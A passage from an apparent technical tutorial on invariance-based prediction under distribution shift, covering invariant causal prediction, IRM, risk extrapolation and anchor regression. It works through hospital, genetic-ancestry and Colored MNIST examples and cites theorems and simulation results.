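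*Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) reports that the accuracy of polygenic scores varies as much between African ancestries from different regions as between continental groups outside Africa. Treating "African" as one environment therefore averages over much of the variation an analyst would want to use.

Distance from the training data can also distort the scores. Ding and colleagues found that the score rose or fell with distance for 82 of the 84 traits. For 30 traits, the score rose with distance while the trait fell, or the reverse. Comparing the average scores of two populations can therefore suggest that the wrong one has more of the trait.

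#### Do the genetic effects differ?

Most of the evidence suggests that accuracy falls for reasons other than genes working differently in different populations. In one of Ding and colleagues' simulations, every variant had the same effect in everyone, yet accuracy was still four times as high in the closest tenth of people as in the most distant tenth. Their accuracy measure for real patients also assumes equal effects. A loss of accuracy is therefore not a sign that the outcome mechanism has changed.

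Two other differences can produce it, and the first is linkage. Suppose an unmeasured variant has the same effect on a trait everywhere, and a score uses a nearby marker in its place. If the marker's correlation with the variant is 0.9 in one population and 0.3 in another, the marker captures 81% of the variation that the variant causes in the first population and 9% in the second. The marker is therefore an unstable feature despite the variant's constant effect. Using language proficiency in place of age in two cities causes the same problem.

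Populations also differ in how common a variant is. A variant with frequency p and an effect of β per copy contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of a trait. At a frequency of 50% this is 0.5β², and at 5% it is 0.095β², less than a fifth as much. Wang, Guo and colleagues estimated in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (2020) that differences in linkage and frequency together explain 70% to 80% of the accuracy that European-based scores lose in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes.

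That leaves room for some difference in effects, which researchers can look for in people with mixed ancestry. These people's DNA contains stretches from different ancestral populations, so the effects of those stretches can be compared in people who live in similar conditions. In 2023 Kangcheng Hou and colleagues compared African and European stretches in 53,001 people with both ancestries and estimated a correlation of 0.95 between their effects across 38 traits. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes between human groups across traits* (2025) estimated a correlation of effects of 0.98 between UK Biobank participants of African and European ancestry for 47 of 53 measured traits.

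These results support treating ancestry groups as environments in a search for causal variants, at least for traits that depend little on local conditions. The support is weaker for smoking, where a gene's effect presumably depends on whether cigarettes are cheap and socially acceptable. Equal effects also do not ensure that a score built from markers will predict well across groups. More varied training data can help, partly because some important variants are rare in Europeans. In the 2023 study of African populations, diverse data helped most for haemoglobin concentration and white blood cell count, where variants that are common only in certain ancestries have large effects.

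If the differences form a continuum, an analyst need not divide it into groups. Heinze-Deml and colleagues extended ICP to environments described by a continuous variable, and genetic distance could be that variable. The method would still require that genetic distance not affect the trait except through the recorded features. Ancestry is often associated with income, diet and discrimination, so an analyst would have to justify this assumption separately for each trait.

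### Stable without being causal, causal without looking stable

Li and colleagues give an example of a false association that can appear in many populations. A school admits pupils whose combined score for grades, tests and sport is high enough. Even if grades and sporting ability are unrelated among applicants, they will be negatively correlated among those admitted, because pupils with poor grades needed higher scores elsewhere, such as in sport, to get in. Comparing schools reveals the problem if their admission rules differ. If they all use the same rule, the correlation appears in every school, and adding more schools only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. In Li and colleagues' simulations of two schools, the causal conclusions were reliable when the admission rules depended on different variables and unreliable when those variables overlapped heavily.

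The genetic equivalent is a marker so close to a hidden causal variant that people in every population inherit the two together. Mistaking the marker for the cause is a problem when looking for a drug target, but it may be harmless for prediction, since the marker will work in any population where the two still occur together.

A real cause can also appear unstable because it is too rare in one population to detect, the sample is too small, or the analyst assumes the wrong shape for the relation. For example, if Y = X² in every population, a straight line fitted where X is near 1 has a slope of about 2, while one fitted where X is near 3 has a slope of about 6. An analyst who tests only straight lines would therefore reject X as a cause, even though its relation to Y is stable.

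Hidden common causes have a similar effect. With a single feature, Roquero Gimenez and Zou's result for linear models says that ordinary regression in environment e gives the slope

β + η / Var_e(X)

where β is the causal effect and η measures the contribution of the hidden cause. Both are the same in every environment, but the slope changes whenever the variance of X does. This is why the slope in the earlier frailty example fell from 1.5 to 1.25. An analyst who saw those slopes in two populations might conclude that severity matters less in the second, when its effect is identical in both.

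### Questions to ask about a population

1. **Could membership of the population affect the outcome by a route that no feature records?** A deletion of some other gene usually passes this test. A continent rarely does.
2. **Do the features include the causes themselves or only stand-ins for them?** If they are stand-ins, as genetic markers usually are, ask whether the link between stand-in and cause is the same in each population.
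3. **Do the populations differ in whatever might create a false association?** Schools with one admission rule, or populations with the same linkage near a variant, can't expose it.
4. **How many separate histories do they represent?** Count branches of the family tree or groups of connected countries before counting species or nations.
5. **Is each population large and varied enough to show an effect that exists?** Otherwise a failure to find the effect there says little about its stability.
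6. **Is the border between the populations real, or a line across a continuum?** If it is a line, see whether the result survives moving it.
7. **What is known about the target population itself?** Agreement among the training populations cannot answer this, and a direct comparison of one critical step may be worth more than another ten populations.

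## Testing which sets of variables predict stably

The worst-case theorem holds for any invariant set, so a developer who doesn't know the causal parents can still use it by finding such a set in the data. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tries every possible set of features:

1. Pick a set S. The empty set counts, and means predicting the same average for everybody.
2. Fit the outcome using only the features in S.
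3. Test whether the coefficients and the residuals (the errors that remain) agree across environments.
4. Keep S unless the test rejects agreement at a chosen level α, usually 5%.
5. After testing every set, report the features that all the surviving sets share.

For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two versions of the test. One fits a line to the data from all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The other, which is faster, fits a single line to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the rest.

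### ICP on hospitals A and B

Two features give four sets to test. With unlimited data from hospitals A and B, the fits are:

| Features | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.00 | 4.00 | Reject |
| X1 (severity) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Keep |
| X2 (chart entry) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.24 | Reject |
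| X1 and X2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Reject |

ICP accepts only {X1}, so it returns severity. The faster test gives the same result. For the chart entry alone, the pooled slope is 0.50, which leaves a residual variance of 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B. ICP does not select for accuracy, and the set it accepts predicts worse in both hospitals than either rejected set that contains the chart entry.

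The answer depends on how A and B differ:

| A and B differ in | Sets that pass | ICP reports |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of severity, and charting | {X1} | X1 |
| Charting only | the empty set, {X1} | nothing |
| Spread of severity only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 |
| Neither | all four | nothing |

If the spread of severity is the same in both hospitals, so is the variance of the outcome, and the empty set passes. ICP reports only the variables that all passing sets share, so once the empty set passes, ICP reports no variables. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, expect this to happen in most cases where the environments don't vary enough.

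### What ICP guarantees

Suppose the outcome mechanism is the same in all training environments and there are no hidden common causes. Let S\* be the set of causal parents. Then

P(every reported feature is in S\*) ≥ 1 − α

Because S\* is invariant, a valid test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever the test keeps S\*, ICP includes S\* among the sets it intersects, so the intersection can't contain any feature outside S\*.

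The argument doesn't depend on what happens to any other set. ICP doesn't need to correct for the number of tests it runs, because wrongly keeping a set can only remove features from those it reports. Peters and colleagues get confidence intervals for the coefficients in a similar way, by merging the intervals from all the surviving sets. The merged intervals contain the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

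In simulations of 100 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, ICP reported a non-cause in at most about 5% of datasets, as guaranteed, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in at least one scenario. ICP was less successful at finding exactly the right set. It did best in 23 scenarios, while LiNGAM, a method that uses noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, did best in 54.

This guarantee is about causes, but our developer wants predictions. The features ICP returns may be only some of the parents, and a subset of the parents need not be invariant. When A and B differ only in charting, ICP returns no features, and predicting the average for everybody gives an error of 2.00 in hospital C. Predicting from {X1}, one of the surviving sets, gives an error of 1.00 there. For prediction, the list of surviving sets is more useful than their intersection, although the developer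 then has to choose from the list.

### The parents are the smallest invariant set

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) works out what that list contains when data are unlimited. Under certain conditions, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the outcome's causal parents and none of its descendants. The parents are then the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one. For example, if the records also include age, which affects damage only through severity, then both {severity} and {severity, age} are invariant.

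This matters little for prediction, because once we know the parents, other non-descendants add no information about the outcome. With enough data, every set on the list therefore gives the same predictions. It matters more to someone looking for a drug target, since a large invariant set may consist mostly of features that don't affect the outcome.

The theorem makes two demands on how the environments vary:

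- **Parent activation:** if a set lacks any of the parents, the distribution of the outcome given that set must differ between some environments.
- **Descendant activation:** if a set contains any descendant, the distribution of the outcome given that set must differ between some environments.

Parent activation and descendant activation can each fail while the other holds. If hospitals differ only in charting, parent activation fails, so a set of variables that is too small passes the test. Descendant activation fails if the hospitals differ only in the spread of severity, and a set that includes the chart entry then passes.

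A failure of parent activation harms ICP more, because it shrinks the intersection. If descendant activation fails instead, the intersection in the table above is still correct. The danger for prediction is greater, however, because the most accurate surviving set then includes the chart entry, which fails in a hospital like C.

### How much variety is enough?

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can find all the parents, given enough data, under any of three designs. The first sets each feature to a value other than its usual mean, using a separate environment for each feature. The second changes each feature's noise, again in separate environments. The third needs only one extra environment, in which the noise of every feature changes by a random amount. Hospitals look most like the third design, except that nobody ensures that their differences leave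 the outcome mechanism unchanged.

Intervening on just one parent is enough to identify the whole set of parents, barring numerical coincidences, if all the other parents directly affect it and it affects none of them. An intervention on a descendant only rules out that descendant, and an intervention on a feature unrelated to everything else is useless.

The coincidences deserve some attention in medicine. Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes that cancel, which we can translate into hospital terms. Let damage be Y = X + W + U, where X is severity and W is the effect of treatment. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, so W = −X + N, where N is noise with the same distribution as X. Consider three hospitals:

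- In the first, nothing is fixed, and Y = N + U.
- In the second, every patient has average severity (X = 0), and again Y = N + U.
- In the third, every patient gets the same treatment (W = 0), and Y = X + U.

The distribution of damage is the same in all three, so the empty set passes even though severity and treatment both cause damage. Their effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but near-cancellation is plausible because good treatment is meant to offset severity, and detecting the remaining difference takes a lot of data.

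Patel simulated the loss of parent activation with 1,000 features, four of them parents, and five environments. Each reported set was scored by dividing the number of features it shared with the true set by the number in either set. The intersection scored 0.41 when every altered environment disturbed every parent, 0.15 when only one environment disturbed each parent, and 0.03 when none did. As the scores fell, the reported sets contained fewer features, with at most 0.12 wrong features per run on average. Each figure comes from only eight runs.

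*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that one environment plus two sufficiently different ones can identify the entire causal diagram, even when the relations are nonlinear. The noise must be Gaussian, there can be no hidden common causes, and every equation must be the same in all environments, so that only the amount of noise changes. Hospitals A and B don't qualify, because their charting equations differ. ICP would fail in Montagna's environments, because the outcome's own noise must change there too, so even the true parents would not pass ICP's test. How much the environments need to vary therefore depends on what the method assumes to be constant.

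### Tests that reject too often

ICP's guarantee requires a test that wrongly rejects the true parents at most 5% of the time. Such tests exist for linear relations with Gaussian noise. Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that when the shape of the relation is unknown, no useful test can be guaranteed to stay within this limit without further assumptions. They compared several nonlinear tests in simulations and found one that was fairly robust. It fits a flexible model to the pooled data and compares the distribution of the residuals between environments. High power was still hard to achieve when the outcome had more than two parents.

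Patel measured how badly tests can go wrong, using simulations with 10 features and five environments. These are the false-rejection rates for the true parents, where the intended rate is 0.05, and the rates at which each test correctly rejected the parents plus one descendant:

| Test | False rejections, linear relation | False rejections, relation that levels off | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
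| Compare cases with similar predicted outcomes | 0.493 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Flexible model, compare all residuals | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible model, compare cases with similar features | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

The first test fails because two patients with the same predicted outcome can have very different features. If the model is slightly wrong, its errors then differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the outcome mechanism. The generalised covariance measure requires estimating how likely each case is to come from each environment, given its features. When environments differ strongly, the features nearly determine the environment, and this estimate becomes unreliable.

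ICP is informative only if the environments differ, but if they differ so much that they share few similar patients, there is little to compare.

A false-rejection rate of 0.493 lowers the guarantee from 95% to about 51%. Patel therefore chose the last test in the table, which comes close to the intended rate. However, that test rejected a set consisting of the parents and an unstable descendant at a rate of only 0.280, so the set passed in 72% of runs. ICP's intersection still excludes the descendant as long as the parents alone also pass. A developer who picks the most accurate passing set is likely to include the descendant, since it usually improves accuracy in training. Picking the smallest passing set is safer when the test often fails to reject such additions.

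### Reading the list of surviving sets

ICP's report is empty in the first three of these cases, so a developer has to look at the list to tell them apart:

| What survives | Likely reasons |
|---|---|
| The empty set | Environments too similar, too few cases, or causes that cancel |
| Several non-empty sets with no feature in common | Features that can replace one another, or too few cases |
| No set at all | A hidden common cause, the wrong functional form, a changed outcome mechanism, or a test that rejects too often |
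| Sets with features in common | Success, or a wrong set that looks stable |

**Low power** produces the first two patterns. Suppose severity has variance 1.0 in one hospital and 1.2 in another, so that the outcome has variance 2.0 in the first and 2.2 in the second. An 80% chance of detecting the difference in outcome variance at the 5% level requires about 3,500 patients per hospital. With fewer patients, the empty set will often pass.

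In Patel's simulations, a first step narrowed 1,000 features to 10 candidates. At a sample size of 500, the test wrongly kept an average of 0.8 of the 10 single-feature sets. One such mistake is enough to mislead a developer who takes the smallest surviving set, but it usually leaves the intersection of the surviving sets empty. At a sample size of 2,000, no single-feature set passed, but the smallest surviving set still contained 0.62 wrong features on average, while the intersection contained none.

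When several sets pass the test but share no feature, Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest looking for defining sets, which are minimal groups of features with at least one member in every set that passed. If the test is valid, a defining set contains at least one parent with probability at least 1 − α. The researchers found seven defining sets in their fertility data, the smallest being the pair of child mortality measures.

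When there are hidden common causes, often no set of variables passes the test. In the earlier example of unrecorded frailty H (X1 = H + E and Y = X1 + H + U), the slope was 1.5 with Var(E) = 1 and 1.25 with Var(E) = 3, so a test comparing one hospital of each kind rejects {X1}. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of Y is 6 in the first hospital and 8 in the second.

Peters and colleagues describe a way out if the hidden cause itself has the same distribution everywhere and the environments don't affect it. Instead of fitting a regression, the analyst looks for a slope g that makes the distribution of Y − g·X1 the same in all environments. Here the variance of that quantity is

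(1 − g)²·Var(X1) + 2(1 − g) + 2

Var(X1) is 2 in one hospital and 4 in the other, so the residual variances are equal only at g = 1, the causal slope. With many features, the analyst must search over combinations of slopes, and the work grows exponentially with the number of features.

**The wrong functional form** can also leave no surviving set, but it can do worse and produce a confident mistake. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example in which the environment shifts only X1, and

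Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + U
X2 = 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + V

where U and V are independent Gaussian noise with equal variance. The only parent of Y is X1, but the relation is curved, so a test that fits straight lines rejects {X1}. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = X1² + U + V, and therefore

Y = X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.5·(U − V)

This is linear in X1 and X2, and its noise is independent of both. So only {X1, X2} passes, and linear ICP reports X2, an effect of Y, as a cause. The output shows no sign of the error, but repeating the analysis with a flexible model would reveal it, because {X1} would then pass as well. The coefficients in this example are finely tuned, so the mistake should be rare in this exact form.

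In very large samples, such as hundreds of thousands of intensive-care patients, even trivial differences between hospitals are statistically significant, so a strict test would probably reject every set of variables. A developer may then prefer a method that tolerates small differences and penalises large ones.

### Too many sets to test

With p features there are 2^p sets to test, which is about a million for 20 features, a billion for 30, and 10³⁰ for 100. The analyst can stop early without changing the result if the empty set passes, or if two sets that pass have no feature in common, because ICP will then return no features. Otherwise the analyst can limit the size of the sets, or first use an ordinary regression method to discard features that don't help to predict the outcome. For yeast, Peters and colleagues kept ten candidates per gene and tested sets of at most three, which makes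 176 sets. If the regression step keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2α.

Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the search and still be fast in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture (P ≠ NP) is false. They considered linear prediction in two environments and assumed that the analyst knows all variances and covariances exactly. Deciding whether any set of features has the same best coefficients in both environments, with at least one coefficient non-zero, is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would therefore also give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one.

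The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into two environments. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all k clauses in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "v1 is true, or v2 is false, or v5 is true". The three variables in a clause can be set in eight ways, seven of which satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven settings in each clause, plus one extra feature, for a total of 7k + 1.

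In the first environment the features are uncorrelated, and every coefficient is 1 whichever set the analyst picks. In the second, extra correlations link options that contradict each other. There, all the coefficients equal 1 only if the set contains the extra feature and exactly one option per clause, with no contradictions. Finding an invariant set is therefore the same as solving the puzzle.

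The problem stays hard even if the analyst knows that at most one such set exists, or will accept a close approximation. But this is a worst-case result, and the problem may be easier on real hospital data. With 20 features, a developer can test all the sets.

#### Penalising unstable features

For larger problems, Gu and colleagues examine only sets of at most k features. For each feature j, they find the most stable small set that contains it, and let w_j measure how much the predictions from that set still vary between environments. They then choose coefficients β that minimise

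½·(mean squared error) + γ·Σ w_j·|β_j|

with every feature scaled to variance 1 in the pooled data. A stable feature has w_j = 0 and escapes the penalty. With 100 features and k = 2, there are 5,050 sets to examine.

In hospitals A and B with k = 1, severity has weight 0 and the chart entry has weight 0.22. Raising γ moves the line gradually from the pooled solution to the causal one (coefficients are in the original units):

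| γ | Line | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32·X1 + 0.39·X2 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 3.21 |
| 1.07 | 0.66·X1 + 0.19·X2 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 1.75 |
| 2.14 or more | X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The intermediate line cuts the pooled line's error in C by nearly half and increases the error by only 0.10 in A and 0.19 in B. ICP does not allow this kind of compromise, because each set either includes a feature or excludes it.

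The method is guaranteed to reach the causal solution only if every parent belongs to some invariant set of at most k features. Severity meets this condition by itself. In the earlier treatment-policy example, severity and treatment were stable only together, so k would have to be at least 2. If many causes are stable only as a group, k must be large and the search becomes exponential again.

Gu and colleagues tried the method with k = 2 on the daily returns of two property stocks, using 199 features made from same-day and previous-day returns of large American companies. They trained on two periods of 100 days, chose the penalties on the next 200 days, and tested on four later periods of 100 days. They measured R² in the worst of the four test periods, where 0 means no better than predicting the average return. Their method averaged 0.131 for one stock and 0.048 for the other. Anchor regression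 averaged −0.199 and −0.018, and the best other competitor on each stock averaged 0.051 and −0.006. Two stocks are weak evidence, but the penalty worked on them with far more features than ICP could search exhaustively.

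## Training a model with an invariance penalty

The methods in the previous section all choose among predefined features, so they don't suit images, whose individual pixels mean little. A shape may have a stable relation to a tumour, but it depends on thousands of pixels. Long medical records have the same problem, since one hourly blood pressure reading means little without the readings around it.

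Testing sets of raw features can miss a stable relation even when there are only two inputs. Suppose hospitals A and B store only the sum S = X1 + X2 and the difference D = X1 − X2, where X1 is severity and X2 is the chart entry. The relation to organ damage differs between the hospitals for S, for D and for the pair, so ICP rejects every set. But (S + D)/2 is severity, which has the same relation to damage in both hospitals. To find it, a method has to build new features from the recorded ones. In image models a neural network does this, and its output is called the learned representation.

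### Deriving invariant risk minimisation

With Φ for the representation, w for the final predictor and R_e for the average error in environment e, Arjovsky and colleagues write invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: for every training environment e, no other w has a lower R_e on the same Φ

For squared error, the constraint means that the average outcome at each value of Φ is the same in every environment where that value occurs. This is deliberately weaker than invariance, because the spread of the outcome around its average may differ. For example, one hospital may measure damage less precisely than another, but that does not change the best prediction.

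Solving this problem directly is hard because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it in three steps:

1. They turned the constraint into a penalty. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best w for each environment, but it behaves badly. If Φ shrinks the chart entry to a tiny multiple of itself, the best weight on it becomes huge, so the penalty stays large until the multiple reaches exactly zero and then drops suddenly.
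2. They used the gradient of the error with respect to w instead. For the usual error measures it is zero exactly when w is optimal, and it changes smoothly.
3. They fixed w at the number 1. Otherwise, training could shrink Φ and enlarge w to match, which leaves every prediction unchanged but drives the penalty towards zero.

With w fixed, Φ is the whole predictor. The practical form, which they call IRMv1, is

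minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Setting λ to 0 gives pooled training, and a larger λ puts more weight on invariance. For squared error, the derivative in each environment is 2(E[Φ²] − E[YΦ]), which is zero when multiplying all the predictions in that environment by a constant would not improve them. Clinical statisticians do nearly the same check when they regress outcomes on predictions and see whether the slope is 1.

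The pooled line from hospitals A and B, 0.32·X1 + 0.39·X2, fails this check. Its predictions have a slope of 1.37 in A, where they are too close to the average, and 0.93 in B, where they are too extreme. Predictions from severity alone have a slope of 1 in both hospitals.

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRM with pooled training and ICP in eight simulated set-ups, each with three training environments. The set-ups included hidden common causes and inputs scrambled like S and D above. IRM recovered the causal coefficients most accurately in all eight, while ICP usually reported too few causes.

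### Colored MNIST

IRM's first test on images used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped that label in 25% of cases. A model that predicted the final label from the digit alone could therefore be right at most 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green to match the final label, except in 20% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment, the colour did not match the final label in 90% of cases.

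| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The model trained on pooled data relied on colour because colour predicted the label correctly in 85% of the training cases and the digit in only 75%. The model trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) mostly ignored colour, even though it had only two environments to learn from.

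The comparison favored IRM because the original study chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* A developer could not do this for a new hospital. Kamath and colleagues trained each method 100 times with random settings and squared error. IRM still usually had a lower test error than pooled training. But when they chose among the IRM models using only training data, the chosen model did notably worse in the test environment than predicting zero, the midpoint between the two labels, for every image.

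### A wrong line with no penalty

Colour is a single unstable feature with only two values, and the experimenters knew it was unstable. Hospitals A and B also have one unstable feature, but IRM fails on them even with unlimited data.

For a line Φ = w1·X1 + w2·X2, a zero penalty in both hospitals gives two equations:

A: w1² + 2·w1·w2 + 3·w2² = w1 + 2·w2
B: 3·w1² + 12·w1·w2 + 17·w2² = 3·w1 + 8·w2

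They are quadratic, so they can have several solutions. Here they have four:

| Line with zero penalty | Error in A | Error in B | Training total | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average for everybody) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.463·X1 + 0.597·X2 | 1.27 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 7.15 |
| 0.568·X1 − 0.176·X2 | 1.78 | 3.71 | 5.49 | 0.77 |

IRM chooses the zero-penalty line with the lowest total training error, which is 1.88, compared with 2.00 for the severity line. The chosen line gives severity a negative weight, although sicker patients suffer more damage. In hospital C, its error is more than twice the pooled line's error of 3.21.

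If all the variables are Gaussian, the wrong line also meets the constraint of the original IRM problem, because the average damage among patients with a given prediction equals that prediction in both hospitals. The three simplifying steps that lead to the practical shortcut therefore do not cause this failure.

The line's residual variance is 1.27 in A and 0.61 in B, while predicting from severity leaves a variance of 1.00 in both. IRM does not compare these variances because it allows the noise in the outcome to differ between hospitals. A developer who believes that the noise is the same everywhere should compare them, and here the comparison would have ruled out the line.

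### Penalising unequal errors

Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds a version of this comparison into training. It adds a penalty on the variance of the errors across environments:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e R_e(Φ) + τ · Var_e(R_e(Φ))

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the method that appeared as VREx in the intensive-care comparison. With a large τ it rules out the line above, whose errors in A and B are far apart.

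It does not select severity either. Many lines have equal errors in A and B, and the best of them is about 0.45·X1 + 0.44·X2, with an error of 0.52 in both. Its error in C is 3.21, no better than the pooled line's. The same line also minimises the larger of the two training errors. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that minimising the worst training error is equivalent, under mild conditions, to pooled training with different weights on the environments. Here the weight on A is about nine times the weight on B. Such reweighting gives no more protection against a new charting habit.

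Using both conditions works in this case. Regressing outcomes on the equal-error line's predictions gives a slope of 1.13 in A and 0.78 in B, so IRM's penalty excludes that line. Of the four lines with no IRM penalty, only severity has equal errors. For Gaussian variables, if every hospital has a slope of 1 and the same residual variance, then the whole distribution of damage given the prediction is the same in every hospital, which is invariance in the full sense.

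### How many environments does IRM need?

A third training hospital would usually have ruled out the wrong line. In C, for instance, the slope of damage on that line's predictions is about −0.90 instead of 1. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a general result for linear models. If there are d inputs and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, about

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different environments ensure that a predictor invariant in training is invariant everywhere. With d = 2 and r = 1 this is three, so A and B are one hospital short. For the 392 inputs of a Colored MNIST image and r = 1, it is 783. Arjovsky and colleagues call the bound pessimistic and point out that two environments were enough in their experiments.

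*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper count of the environments needed for classification. In its model, the outcome is +1 or −1, and each value is equally frequent from one environment to the next. Stable features are Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the outcome in the same way in every environment. Another k features are unstable, and their means and variance change with the environment. The developer sees only a mixture of all these features. If the mixture is linear, the environments are varied enough, and the number of environments E is greater than k, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features. If E is at most k, IRM relies on unstable features.

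The proof of the negative half shows how an unstable feature can appear stable. It combines the unstable features using a weight vector p of length 1. In environment e, the combination has mean ±p·μ_e, where μ_e holds the means of the unstable features, and variance σ_e². The best weight on the combination for telling the two outcomes apart is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². This weight is the same in every environment if p·μ_e = c·σ_e² for some constant c. These E equations in k unknowns have a solution when E is at most k and the vectors of means are linearly independent. IRM then includes the combination, because it satisfies the constraint and improves accuracy in training.

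A and B are two environments with one unstable feature, which suggests that IRM should have succeeded. But the spread of severity differs between them, while this model holds the distribution of the stable features fixed. The theorem also excludes this borderline case through one of its conditions on variety. The condition requires a certain ratio to differ between two environments. With one unstable feature, the ratio is the same for both:

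(σ_A²·μ_B − σ_B²·μ_A) / (μ_B − μ_A)

The same cancellation occurs whenever there is exactly one more environment than there are unstable features, so the proof needs at least two more.

In a simulation with three stable and six unstable features, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM generally did about as badly as pooled training until there were more than six environments. It then came close to the best stable predictor. Training often ended at the pooled solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

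Hospital records probably contain far more than six unstable features, including local charting habits, test-ordering rules and treatment policies. Londschien and colleagues had only nine databases, and most developers have fewer.

#### Nonlinear models

The count gives no guarantee for neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and the pooled solution everywhere else. Almost no training cases fall where it uses the pooled solution, so its IRM penalty is close to zero.

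In their theorem, the share of training cases on which this predictor can differ from the best stable one is at most

exp(−k · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

where ε > 1 sets the size of the region around the training data. With 100 unstable features and ε = 2, this is fewer than four cases in a million, so a developer would need an enormous sample to notice the difference. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, the predictor matches the pooled solution on nearly every case. If the unstable relations are also reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 90% of the time.

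The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. The result also requires the new environment to be far from the training environments. With the numbers above and five training environments, a shift of about 3.4 standard deviations in a typical unstable feature makes the predictor match the pooled solution on about 95% of new cases. Changes in equipment or units might produce shifts that large, but ordinary differences between patients would not. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to risk extrapolation and similar methods, so switching penalties does not avoid the problem.

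### The gap between IRM and its practical form

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that more environments do not cure. Their example simplifies Colored MNIST to two inputs, each +1 or −1. The digit disagrees with the outcome in 10% of cases everywhere. The colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the new one. These are half the mean squared errors, with λ so large that the penalty must be zero:

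| | Training 1 | Training 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM problem | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The original problem's solution is correct and uses only the digit. The practical form relies on colour even more than pooled training does. Among predictors whose prediction changes sign when both inputs do, four have zero penalty, as in the hospital example. Here, however, the wrong ones have zero penalty in every environment of this type, including the new one. Adding training environments would change which predictor is chosen only if colour disagreed with the outcome in more than about 29% of training cases on average.

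The two forms differ because the practical one only tests whether rescaling all the predictions would help. The wrong predictor passes that test, even though the same prediction corresponds to different average outcomes in the two training environments. When it predicts 0.29, the average outcome is 0.38 in the first and 0.50 in the second. A developer could see this by plotting average outcomes against predictions separately for each hospital, instead of relying on a single slope.

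The harm in this example affects only the size of the predictions, because all the predictors except 0 give any particular case the same label. That would matter for a hospital that uses predicted risks, but not for one that uses only yes-or-no classifications. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, the practical form did about as well as pooled training. With settings chosen on training data, both did about as badly as predicting 0.

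Even the original IRM problem can have the wrong solution when several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each have a stable relation to the outcome when used alone, but not when used together. Predicting from the first gives an error of 0.47 in every environment. Predicting from the second gives an error between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on how much that feature varies. If the second feature varies a lot in the training environments, IRM's solution uses it. In environments where that feature hardly varies, the resulting model does almost no better than always predicting 0.

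Finite samples also make λ hard to choose. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments in which exact IRM finds the right predictor. When they changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, only the predictor that always outputs 0 still met the constraint exactly. They knew of no principled way to choose a λ large enough to have an effect but small enough to tolerate such chance differences.

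### Anchor regression

Anchor regression penalises differences in average error instead. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from an anchor A, a variable such as hospital identity that influences the others but that none of them influences. For a linear predictor Xβ the objective is

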